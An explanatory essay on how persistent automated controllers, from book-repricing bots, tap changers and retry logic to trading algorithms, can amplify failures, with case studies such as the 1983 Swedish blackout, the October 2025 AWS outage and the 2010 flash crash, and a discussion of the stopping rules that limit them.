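# Runaway goal-seeking in automated systems: how persistent controllers amplify failures, and what stopping rules require

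## How a goal-seeking controller works and how its work can end

A controller is a device or program that measures something, compares the measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats, autopilots and cruise control work this way. An AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to complete a task in a series of actions, is a controller in a looser sense. In runaway goal-seeking, a controller keeps acting after its actions have stopped helping, makes matters worse by doing so, and stops only when someone or something outside it intervenes. Engineers saw versions of this failure in the steam age, and it has since occurred in stock markets, aircraft, power grids and cloud computing.

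In one of the simplest cases, a researcher went to Amazon in the spring of 2011 to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print text on developmental biology. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, reports that Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. A day later both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and by that evening the more expensive one was priced at $3,536,675.57.

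Eisen kept reloading the page until he could see the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.268, doubling it roughly every three days. At that rate, a $135 book takes about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to reach $23,698,655.93, the peak price on April 18.

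Each rule made some commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, with the markup covering the cost of buying profnath's copy to fill the order. But neither program had an upper limit, and the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, so each round of repricing pushed the prices higher. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22 percent, the prices would have drifted slowly downwards, with no lower limit to stop them.

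On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had finally checked it, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price had risen again, to $237.19, by April 23, so the reset had apparently left the pricing rules unchanged.

### The parts of a control loop

A room thermostat has the same parts, more simply arranged. Someone sets the target, say 20°C. A sensor measures 18°C, so the error is two degrees. The action is to run the furnace, and the process it acts on is the room, including its air, walls and draughts. As the room warms, the sensor takes a new reading, which closes the loop. A heater on a timer doesn't use new readings, so it runs for its set hour regardless of the room's temperature.

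Heat takes time to reach the sensor, so a thermostat that turns the furnace off only when it reads 20°C will overshoot. A well-designed thermostat turns the furnace off a little early.

Each pricing program was a controller in this sense. Its target was a fixed ratio to the rival's price, its measurement was the rival's listing, and its action was a new listing of its own. Both programs worked perfectly by that standard, each removing its own error every day. But the process each program acted on included the other program, whose next price change reopened the gap. Neither seller had designed the loop that the two programs formed, and no part of it compared the price with any estimate of what a book about flies is worth. Financial markets contain loops of this kind that complete a cycle in fractions of a second, and one of them contributed to the flash crash of 2010.

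### A one-line model of the error

Suppose a controller acts in proportion to the error. Let *k* stand for how hard it reacts, and *g* for how much each unit of action reduces the error. One round of action then removes *kg* times the error, which leaves:

next error = (1 − *kg*) × present error

The product *kg*, called the loop gain, measures how strongly one round of action changes the error that the next round responds to. Its size and sign determine how the error changes over repeated rounds.

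| Loop gain *kg* | Error multiplies each round by | What happens | Size of error after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Shrinks steadily | About a thousandth |
| 1 | 0 | Vanishes in one round | Zero |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Overshoots, then settles | About a thousandth |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | Swings ever wider | About 58-fold |
| 0 | 1 | Stays as it was | Unchanged |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | Grows steadily | About 58-fold |

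With a loop gain of 0.5, a room that is two degrees too cold is one degree too cold after one round and half a degree too cold after the next. If an electrician has wired the heating signal to the air conditioner, the controller reacts as strongly as before, but its action has the opposite effect. The two-degree error grows to three degrees, the controller responds more strongly to the larger error, and the error grows to four and a half. The book's price grew in the same way, but was multiplied by 1.268 each round instead of 1.5.

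The designer chooses *k*, but *g* depends on the environment and can change while the controller is running. A controller that uses only the present error cannot detect this change. It responds to a large error with a large correction, which is the right response when *g* is positive but the worst one when *g* is negative.

In theory such growth has no end, but real equipment eventually reaches saturation, the state in which a controller's means of action are at their limit. The air conditioner, for example, cannot run above full power.

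The other route to growing error is overcorrection, where the action points the right way but is too strong. *Designing Control Systems* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2011) gives the example of a robot that should stop one metre from a wall. It starts two metres away and measures its distance ten times a second. At a loop gain of 1, it reaches the mark in one step. At any gain above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the last. If the distance reading arrives one step late, that limit falls by half, to 1. At a gain of 1, the robot now moves back and forth past the mark indefinitely, in a cycle of six steps, and at any higher gain the swings grow.

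Nineteenth-century engineers saw this behavior in governors, the parts of steam engines that hold their speed nearly constant, typically by closing the steam valve as the engine speeds up. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described four ways a small disturbance can develop: it can grow, die away, become a growing oscillation, or become an oscillation that dies away. These correspond to the rows of the table. In a good governor, only the two that die away are acceptable. Maxwell also described a governor with adjustable strength, built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. As the adjustments made the regulation more and more rapid, the governor eventually began a dancing motion and the main shaft began to jerk. Maxwell observed that inventors generally overlooked such motions because they naturally focused on how the machine was designed to act.

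The model holds *k* and *g* fixed, which is a simplification because both can vary with conditions in real systems. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) gives an example of a more complicated system that settles down under a feedback rule and also under the same rule with its sign reversed. A reversed sign is therefore a strong reason to expect a runaway, but it doesn't prove that one will happen.

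### Three ways a task can end

A task can end in success. The system stops when it passes a success test, which checks whether it has reached its goal. A thermostat only pauses at this point, because its job is to hold a temperature and the room will cool again.

A system can also stop before reaching its goal if it can detect futility, the condition in which further effort is too unlikely to succeed, or too harmful, to be worthwhile. Or an outside interruption can end the task, for example, when a person pulls the plug, a time limit expires or a fuse blows.

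Computer scientists who study software agents developed terms for the first two endings decades ago. They describe an agent by its beliefs (the facts it has stored), its desires and its intentions, and ask when it should drop an intention. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) credits the standard answers to Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's 1991 work. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also does so when it believes that success is impossible, and an open-minded one when the goal no longer matters. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* describes a programming language, GOAL, in which blind commitment is the default, so an agent keeps each goal until it believes the goal is achieved, unless the programmer has included an explicit instruction to drop it.

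Even blind commitment has advantages. An agent that reconsiders at every step may wander off its goal or spend its time deliberating, and a commitment rule prevents both, according to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026). The same review finds that newer agents built on language models often keep their assignment as an entry in a task list or a note handed from one agent to the next, with no rule for when to drop it. The surrounding software has to record why the task is still active and what event would justify abandoning it. Without that record, an agent told to "fix the failing test" has no rule for stopping before it succeeds.

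The system has to detect both success and futility through its own measurements, so one bad sensor can keep it from stopping for either reason. An outside interruption can use separate information.

A runaway is a failure in which the success and futility endings are missing or broken and the controller's action adds to the harm. Both conditions matter because two other kinds of failure look similar but need different repairs.

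A controller can fail to reach its goal without making things worse. For example, a furnace too small for a very cold night may run until morning without getting the room above 15°C. It has no rule for stopping when the goal is out of reach, but the room would be colder with the furnace off. In the model, once the furnace is saturated, further error produces no further action, so the loop gain is zero rather than negative. The remedy is a bigger furnace. The border between failing and causing harm is not sharp, however, because fuel costs money. If the bill comes to matter more than the warmth, the hours of futile burning start to count as harm.

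The other is the controller with a bad goal. A thermostat set to 35°C by mistake heats the room to 35°C and switches off. Every part of the loop works, including the success test, but the room is too hot for the people in it. A stopping rule, meaning a rule for when a system must stop pursuing its goal and what it does then, would not obviously help here, and someone has to change the target.

The book prices meet the definition of a runaway, though the harm was tiny. Each program had a ratio to maintain, so it had no point at which its work was complete. Neither had a price ceiling, which could have served as a crude test of futility. Each price rise made a sale less likely, even though selling the books was the only reason to list them. The prices kept rising until somebody noticed.

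The pattern may have recurred eleven years later, when Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) recorded another strange Amazon book price. One commenter suggested that such a price could arise when two sellers list a book that neither owns and each charges 10 percent more than the other. Nobody established whether that was the cause.

### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote about the general worry half a century before the book spiral. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people can in principle criticise and correct a machine, but machines act so much faster than people that the criticism may arrive long after it could have made a difference.

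Wiener treated human supervision as a feedback loop too. To prevent a disaster, the supervisor needs both the means to change the machine's course and the information that shows a change is necessary. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand up because they can no longer sense their body's position. With a fast enough machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." The robot with the late sensor has the same problem on a small scale.

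Wiener illustrated the point with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. A boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, and the broom keeps going until the boy is close to drowning and the master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell that stops the broom, he might have drowned before he found it. The boy's goal was reasonable, and he presumably had some idea of how much water was enough, but he had not put that idea into the spell. The broom had no success test or futility test, so it kept carrying water after the trips had stopped being useful and begun to do damage. Only an interruption from outside could stop it, and that depended on the master happening to return in time.

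Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The flaw is partly in the goal itself, since "maximum" names no quantity at which the work is done, and some writers argue that goals in general have this defect. In other examples in the article, the only flaw is a bad goal. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, a goal with a clear endpoint, and gets exactly that as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener treated both problems as literal-minded magic and concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose built into it is the one they really have. The lesson is sound, but it fits the monkey's paw better than the broom, because even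 a correct purpose needs a stopping point.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher whose checkers program had learned to beat him, published a rebuttal in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's rules. This argument has some force against Wiener's claim that machines can outgrow their designers, but much less against the worry about stopping, which doesn't depend on a machine having a will. Both booksellers' programs followed their instructions exactly, yet neither contained the factor of 1.268 that drove the price to $23.7 million.

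## When more effort delivers less: voltage collapse and retry storms

A controller's loop gain can change sign while the controller is running, often because of a capacity limit. Below the limit, asking a power line or a computer server for more brings more, but above it, each extra demand reduces the total that gets through. We can call this change capacity reversal. A controller that answers every shortfall with a larger demand works well below the limit but deepens the shortfall above it, even though its rule hasn't changed. This is worse than saturation alone, since the undersized furnace still delivered all the heat it could.

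### How a tap changer can lower the voltage it is trying to raise

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage for customers. A transformer has two coils of wire, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the two voltages. Many transformers have an automatic tap changer, a switch that adjusts the turns ratio in small steps while power is flowing. The tap changer is a controller with a target voltage for the customers' side, and it moves one step if the voltage stays off target longer than a set delay.

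Suppose a line fails and customers' voltage drops by 5 percent. Electric heaters then draw about 10 percent less power, which reduces the load on the grid. Over the next minute or so, the tap changers bring the voltage back up, and the full demand returns while the line is still out.

A small model shows when this goes wrong. A source with voltage *E* feeds a load with resistance *R* through a line with reactance *X*. Reactance is the opposition to alternating current that arises from the line's magnetic field, and it limits the current without turning power into heat. The current is *E*/√(*R*² + *X*²), and the power that reaches the load is the current squared times *R*:

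*P* = *E*²*R*/(*R*² + *X*²)

Each upward step by the tap changer makes the same heaters and lamps draw more current from the line, which has the same effect on the line as lowering *R*. The results below use *E* = 1 and *X* = 0.5, in relative units.

| Effective resistance *R* | Current in the line | Line voltage at the load | Power delivered *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
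| 0.25 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Delivered power peaks where *R* equals *X*. Halving *R* from 1 to 0.5 raises the power from 0.8 to 1.0. Halving it again raises the current by about a quarter but cuts the line voltage by more than a third, so the power falls back to 0.8.

The heaters have not changed, so the power they receive depends only on their voltage. Customers' voltage therefore peaks at the same point as *P*. Each step up to the peak raises the voltage that the tap changer measures, but further steps lower it. This increases the error, so the tap changer keeps stepping until it reaches the end of its range or something disconnects.

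A real tap changer covers a narrower range than the table, but a grid can also reach the peak by losing lines, which raises *X*. The load with *R* = 1 was receiving 0.8. If half the lines fail and *X* doubles to 1, it receives 0.5, the most that the remaining lines can deliver. Customers' voltage is now down by about a fifth, so the tap changers start to step up, and every step makes matters worse. When *R* reaches 0.75, delivered power has fallen only to 0.48, but the current in the line has risen by 13 percent and the line voltage has fallen by 15 percent.

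The rise in current and drop in voltage matter because protective relays disconnect a line when their measurements suggest a short circuit, which also produces high current and low voltage. *Control of Reactive Shunts* (Safari Tirtashi, 2015), a Lund University thesis, describes a typical collapse as having two stages. Voltage sags for a few minutes while slow devices such as tap changers act, and then relays start disconnecting equipment and the rest of the collapse takes seconds.

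The small model omits two influences described in the thesis. Thermostats keep weakened heaters on for longer, so some of the demand returns even if no tap changer moves. Generators near the customers can support the voltage only until they reach their own limits.

### The Swedish blackout of 27 December 1983

Sweden generates much of its hydropower in the north and uses most of its electricity farther south. Long lines connect the two regions, with limited voltage support along the way. Safari Tirtashi regards the risk of voltage collapse in central and southern Sweden as an inherent weakness of this layout.

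On 27 December 1983, a disconnector, a switch used to isolate equipment, overheated at the Hamra substation and fell to the ground. It caused a fault on a busbar, one of the heavy conductors that join the lines meeting at a substation. Engineers had designed the Swedish grid to survive the loss of any single component, so it should have withstood losing one busbar. But according to *Characterization of Big Events Such as Trips of Big Power Producing Units* (Lexholm, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), Hamra had a shared breaker that split the busbars when it cleared the fault. The grid lost two busbars instead of one, along with two major transmission circuits.

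The remaining lines to the south had to carry more power with less support. Other high-voltage links then disconnected in a cascade until the south lost its connections to northern Sweden, Norway and Denmark. The blackout cut off 7,000 megawatts of demand, and some places had no power for up to six hours.

The north had the opposite problem, a surplus of about 6,000 megawatts. The generators sped up, and within five seconds the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 hertz to 54. Some hydropower units disconnected, the controls on the others cut their output, and twelve seconds after the split the frequency was back to 50.05 hertz. Reducing the turbines' power lowered the frequency, as the controls' designers intended.

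Lexholm and colleagues class the southern half of the event as a typical voltage collapse caused by lost transmission capacity. In *Efficiency of blocking OLTC automation, and its impact on LTVS* (2025), William Nordberg of Svenska kraftnät, the Swedish grid operator, similarly attributes both the 1983 blackout and a second one in 2003 to slow voltage instability, and describes tap changers as often a major facilitator of such collapses. The tap changers' exact contribution in 1983 is hard to separate from that of thermostats and overstretched generators, which also worsen a voltage collapse.

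In the 2003 blackout, a nuclear unit shut down, and five minutes later another overheated disconnector fell, this time on the west coast, and took out two busbars. The voltage collapsed about 90 seconds later, and some four million people in Sweden and Denmark lost power. Ninety seconds is long enough for tap changers to act, but it gives control room operators very little time to work out what has happened.

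### Blocking the tap changers

The obvious remedy is to stop the tap changers when more steps would do harm. The simplest way is to freeze them whenever the grid voltage falls below a set level. Nordberg cautions that voltage readings alone are hard to interpret and can be misleading.

Nordberg tested a more discriminating rule, which Thierry Van Cutsem and Costas Vournas published in 2008. The rule treats the grid as unstable if the customers' voltage falls after a tap changer takes a step meant to raise it. In the error model, this amounts to checking the sign of *g* directly. Because voltage also fluctuates for other reasons, the rule compares moving averages instead of single readings.

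The trial used Svenska kraftnät's computer model of its own grid, at peak load and after a series of faults. Without intervention, a slightly unstable grid collapsed after 467 seconds. Freezing each tap changer when its alarm went off delayed the collapse to 528 seconds, and moving it back to its previous setting delayed it to 589 seconds. The tap changers were speeding up the collapse, but the grid would have failed anyway. In a second case, where the grid was just stable enough to survive, the rule raised a false alarm. With blocking switched off, the tap changers made four more steps, none of them harmful.

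An extra minute or two still helps because it gives other defences time to work. The main one is load shedding, which on a power grid means cutting off some customers to keep supplying the rest. Nordberg concludes that the rule cannot save an unstable grid on its own but might reduce the need for load shedding.

Customers get worse service during the delay. A heater at 90 percent of its normal voltage produces 81 percent of its normal heat, and some motors draw more current at low voltage and may overheat or stall. Moving the tap changers back was the more effective option in the simulation, but it also disturbs customers' voltage more. In a real emergency, a better chance of avoiding a blackout justifies weaker heating for everyone. After a false alarm, customers get weaker heating with no benefit. This is a false stop, meaning that the system stopped pursuing a goal it could still have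 reached without unacceptable harm.

### How retries multiply

Computer services can collapse in a similar way, though they waste capacity for a different reason. A program that sends a request to another usually waits for a fixed time, called the timeout, and retries if it gets no answer. This is sensible if the request was lost, but if the other program is overloaded, the retry adds to the overload.

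This gets much worse in large services, where programs call other programs, which call others in turn. An article in ACM Queue gives the example of the Hadoop file system, which depends on a coordination service called ZooKeeper, which depends on DNS, the internet's naming system. Each has its own timeouts and retries. Suppose that four layers of software sit above a database and that each makes up to three attempts. If the database stops answering, one user's click can lead to 3 calls from the top layer, 9 from the second, 27 from the third and 81 from the fourth to the failing database.

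Even a single layer of retries can keep an overload going indefinitely. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests per second, in the order they arrive, and receives 600 new ones per second. Each user's program waits one second for an answer and makes up to three attempts. The server normally has plenty of spare capacity.

Now suppose the server freezes for ten seconds. Retries add to the new requests, and traffic climbs from 600 to 1,800 requests per second. When the server comes back, about 16,000 requests are waiting. It starts with the oldest, whose senders have already given up. Any new request joins a queue about 16 seconds long and times out too, so its sender tries twice more. The server is working at full speed, but it processes 1,000 requests per second while 1,800 arrive, and all its answers come too late to be useful.

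The overload continues after the ten-second fault ends. To clear it, someone has to cut new requests to below 333 per second, so that the server can handle them even with three attempts each. Between 333 and 1,000 new requests per second, this server has two self-sustaining states, healthy and collapsed, and a brief shock can move it from healthy to collapsed.

Engineers call this a metastable failure. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021) introduced a framework for such failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, based on a decade of experience with very large computer systems. They found that these failures can occur without broken hardware or software bugs, and that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable. Haeberlen (2025) explains in *Modeling Metastability* that a service recovers from an ordinary overload once the shock has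 passed, but stays degraded after a metastable failure.

The examples in the 2021 paper were simplified versions of failures at Facebook, so they didn't show whether other companies had the same problem. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed public incident reports from organisations of many sizes and studied 22 metastable failures in depth. The survey is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but weaker evidence of how common it is, because companies choose which incidents to write up.

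The engineer Marc Brooker welcomed the 2021 paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well (Brooker, 2021). The Swedish blackout, nearly four decades earlier, supports that view.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A large and well-documented case began late on 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. The outage crippled the messaging service Signal for hours and interrupted Amazon's own music and video streaming, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* gives the sequence of events in Pacific time.

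The trigger was a timing error in the programs that maintain DNS records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Several copies of an updating program run side by side. Before applying a set of addresses, each copy checks once that its set is newer than the one in use. That night one copy ran unusually slowly, and after its check a second copy installed a newer set. The slow copy then replaced that set with its own, which was long out of date. The second copy was clearing away old sets and deleted the one that the slow copy had just put into use. This left DynamoDB's regional address with no entries at 11:48 PM, and the automation could not repair the record. Engineers had identified the cause by 12:38 AM and restored the record by 2:25 AM.

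Recovery took longer than it would have after an ordinary failure. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 AM, but they still could not start new virtual machines, the rented computers that AWS calls EC2 instances.

AWS runs these virtual machines on a very large number of physical servers. A management system called DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM) holds a lease on each server, a time-limited record that the server is under its control. DWFM renews each lease by checking in every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual machines already running carried on, but AWS does not start new ones on a server without a lease.

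At 2:25 AM DWFM began to re-establish the leases, but there were so many that the work timed out before it finished. DWFM put each failed attempt back in the queue, which made the queue longer and the next timeout more likely. It kept working but made no progress, even though the original fault was over. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse".

The engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other steps first. At 4:14 AM, nearly two hours after the database came back, they throttled the incoming work and began restarting selected DWFM machines, which emptied the queues. With less work waiting, new leases went through before timing out. By 5:28 AM, about 75 minutes later, every server in the region had a lease. The summary includes no queue lengths or retry rates, so an outsider cannot calculate the loop gain, but the sequence closely matches the definition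 of a metastable failure.

Other automated repairs made things worse that morning. New virtual machines were starting before their network settings had reached them. A separate system was checking the health of AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and the missing settings made some healthy equipment fail these checks. The system removed this equipment from service, put it back when it passed the next check, and then removed it again. This switching increased the checking system's load and delayed its checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 AM engineers turned off the automatic failover. The healthy equipment came back into service, and the connection errors stopped.

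Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, had a similar problem. Its automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but no replacements could start. The affected databases were stuck partway through replacement and could not answer queries. AWS did not finish restoring them until 4:05 AM the next day.

### Limiting retries without losing them

Removing retries would prevent retry storms, but it would also bring back the failures that retries fix. Many faults are brief and unrelated to each other, such as a lost message or one machine restarting. If one request in a hundred fails for such reasons, allowing up to three independent attempts reduces the failure rate to one in a million and adds only about 1 percent more traffic.

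The calculation holds only if the attempts fail independently. In an overload, they all fail for the same reason, so the second and third attempts are unlikely to succeed and they add to the load. A program cannot determine from a single timeout whether the failure is isolated or due to overload, and the common remedies all limit the damage if it responds wrongly.

With exponential backoff, a program waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. This works well when a fixed group of programs keeps retrying, because each sends fewer requests per minute. It helps much less when new users keep arriving steadily. In the server example, backoff would postpone the retries, but each new request would still lead to three attempts, and after a few seconds the traffic would be back at 1,800 per second.

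Programs that fail at the same moment and wait equally long before retrying will also retry at the same moment. Adding a random delay to each wait spreads the retries out, which flattens the peaks in traffic without changing the total.

A retry budget does reduce the total. Under a budget of 10 percent, a program may send at most one retry for every ten new requests. The server in the example would then receive no more than 660 requests per second. A ten-second freeze would leave 6,600 requests waiting, and the server would clear them in about 20 seconds without help. Across four layers, the worst case falls from 81 requests per original request to about 1.5. Allowing only one of the four layers to retry is cruder but has a similar effect, with a worst case of three.

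A retry budget can cause another kind of false stop. When a brief fault affects a fifth of all requests, a 10 percent budget blocks many retries that would have worked. If new requests alone exceed the server's capacity, limiting retries can't prevent the overload.

In that case the server has to shed load, which means rejecting excess requests quickly so that it can answer the rest before they time out. Rejecting requests also uses some capacity, so a large enough flood can still overwhelm the server, and somebody has to choose which requests to refuse. While it was short of capacity, AWS held back background jobs on Lambda, its service for running customers' code, in favour of requests that needed a quick answer. It also throttled its virtual machine service, and many customers still received request-limit errors after DWFM had recovered. AWS removed the last throttles only at 1:50 PM,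 more than eight hours after that recovery. It now plans to limit incoming work in one of the affected systems according to queue length, so the limit should tighten as the backlog grows.

The calling program can also stop sending requests for a while. Software called a circuit breaker counts failed calls to a service. When the count passes a limit, it suspends all calls for a set time and returns an error immediately, which reduces the load on the failing service and spares users a long wait. It then lets a trial request through, and normal traffic resumes if that succeeds. But if only one of a service's twenty databases has failed, a breaker that treats the service as a single unit may cut off the other nineteen. The load-balancer trouble at AWS was a related mistake, since automation removed healthy equipment because of misleading checks. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer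 can remove during a failover.

The right settings for all of these measures depend on how a service behaves under stresses that may never have occurred. In 2021 Bronson and colleagues described guarding systematically against unknown metastable failures as an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) has since shown how to combine queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict the conditions in which a service becomes vulnerable. AWS had tested its systems at scale before the October outage, and afterwards it began building additional tests of DWFM's recovery.

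## When a program reacts to the effects of its own trading

A program that retries a failed request usually can't measure how much work the other side can take. Investors selling large holdings can use trading volume, the number of shares or contracts that change hands, as a rough measure of how much the market can absorb. A busy market can usually absorb a big sale without the price falling much, a quality traders call liquidity. Many investors therefore leave big sales to a program that sells a fixed percentage of the volume, faster when the market is busy and slower when it is quiet. Such a program is a controller whose target is its own share of the trading. Its weakness is that the volume it measures includes its own sales and any further trades those sales set off.

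### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A program of this kind was running during one of the fastest falls in the history of the US stock market. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a staff report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes one liquidity crisis in stock index futures and another in individual stocks. The report's summary, which appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), gives the sequence of events in Eastern time.

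Worries about European debt had helped push the Dow Jones Industrial Average down about 2.5 percent by 2:30 p.m., before the crash began. The most heavily traded index future was the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The report did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, without regard to price or time. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell,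 while this sale took about 20 minutes.

At first there were enough buyers for the contracts the program was selling. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very rapidly and seldom hold much for long. They built up holdings of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 from 2:41 through 2:44. The price of the E-mini fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. Other traders were buying E-minis and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Volume rose throughout, so the program sold faster, even though buyers who intended to keep the contracts had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

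The high-frequency traders then began to pass contracts quickly among themselves, which the report calls a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds.

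At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard, halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that it is triggered when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price more than six index points because there are too few orders on the other side. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. Trading then restarts with an auction like the one that opens each day.

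The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to recover. The selling program continued until about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

### How sales can raise their own target

A small model shows how a volume rule can feed on itself. The numbers are an illustration and do not reconstruct that afternoon. Suppose *V* contracts a minute would change hands without the program, and each contract it sells causes *h* further trades within the same minute. The program then sells 9 percent of the total in the next minute:

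next minute's sales = 0.09 × [*V* + (1 + *h*) × present sales]

Sales level off when next minute's sales equal the present ones, which happens at:

steady sales = 0.09*V*/[1 − 0.09(1 + *h*)]

This fraction's denominator is zero when 1 + *h* is 1/0.09, or about 11.1, so sales never level off if *h* exceeds about 10.1. The table uses an outside volume of 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program always starts by selling 900.

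| Further trades per contract sold, *h* | Sales in the tenth minute | Steady sales per minute | Total volume at the steady level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989 | 989 | 10,989 |
| 5 | 1,952 | 1,957 | 21,739 |
| 9 | 5,862 | 9,000 | 100,000 |
| 12 | 20,154 | None | Keeps growing |

In each of the first three rows, the program makes up exactly 9 percent of the volume, so it meets its target and its own measurements would show nothing wrong. But at *h* = 9 it sells about nine times as much per minute as at *h* = 0, with no increase in outside trading.

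Each minute multiplies the distance between present and steady sales by 0.09(1 + *h*). The loop gain is 1 minus this factor, so it drops from 0.91 at *h* = 0 to 0.1 at *h* = 9 and is negative above *h* = 10.1. At *h* = 9 the loop is still stable, but sales take 22 minutes to get within a tenth of their steady level, slightly longer than the real sale lasted.

Suppose the further trades all come from reselling, and anyone who buys one of the program's contracts resells it within the minute with probability *p*. The contract then changes hands 1/(1 − *p*) times on average, counting the first sale, and the threshold is *p* = 0.91. Sales run away once fewer than 9 percent of these trades deliver a contract to somebody who keeps it. A program set to a higher share reaches the threshold with fewer further trades. At 20 percent, four per contract are enough. Lehalle (2013) describes that share as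 a usual setting in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process*.

Lehalle, then head of quantitative research at a French brokerage, models a longer loop that passes through the stock market. Market makers, firms that earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, purchase most of the program's futures. They don't want the risk, so they sell matching shares. Other market makers buy most of those shares and protect themselves by selling futures, which adds to the volume that the program measures. If this round trip happens *N* times a minute, Lehalle's approximate formula is:

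next minute's sales = 0.08 × (*N* × present sales + normal volume)

Here *N* corresponds to 1 + *h*, and sales in the formula explode only when *N* exceeds 12.5. Lehalle describes the loop as explosive at *N* = 1.1, but at that value the formula as printed settles almost at once. Some futures and shares also leave the loop on each leg of the trip because lasting buyers take them. For *N* to exceed 12.5, those buyers would have to take less than about 4 percent on each leg. In both models, therefore, sales explode only if nearly everyone passes contracts on, though much less reselling is enough to speed up a sale considerably.

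Neither model includes price. Heavy reselling raises trading volume, but the price falls because too few people want to keep what they buy. A price limit would have addressed the falling price directly by making the program wait when bids became too low.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores prices. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle describes a feedback effect in which the burst of reselling sped up the 75,000-contract sale, probably increasing the sale's temporary effect on the price.

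Nanex, a market data supplier, rejected this account. Its founder, Eric Hunsader, called the program "a very good algorithm" in ai-CIO's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade*. He said that it did respond to price, and he blamed the collapse on firms that rapidly resold the contracts. According to ai-CIO, Nanex concluded from trading records supplied by Waddell & Reed that most of the selling took place during the rebound. Waddell & Reed had an interest in clearing its name, though Barclays certified the data.

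Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, report that Nanex also found that the program never took liquidity. A seller takes liquidity by accepting the best bid on the market, which uses up a buy order. Nanex found that the program always posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. It attributed the crash to floods of price quotes and delays in the data feeds, which it thought had created a separate feedback loop. The regulators did not think that data delays were the main cause.

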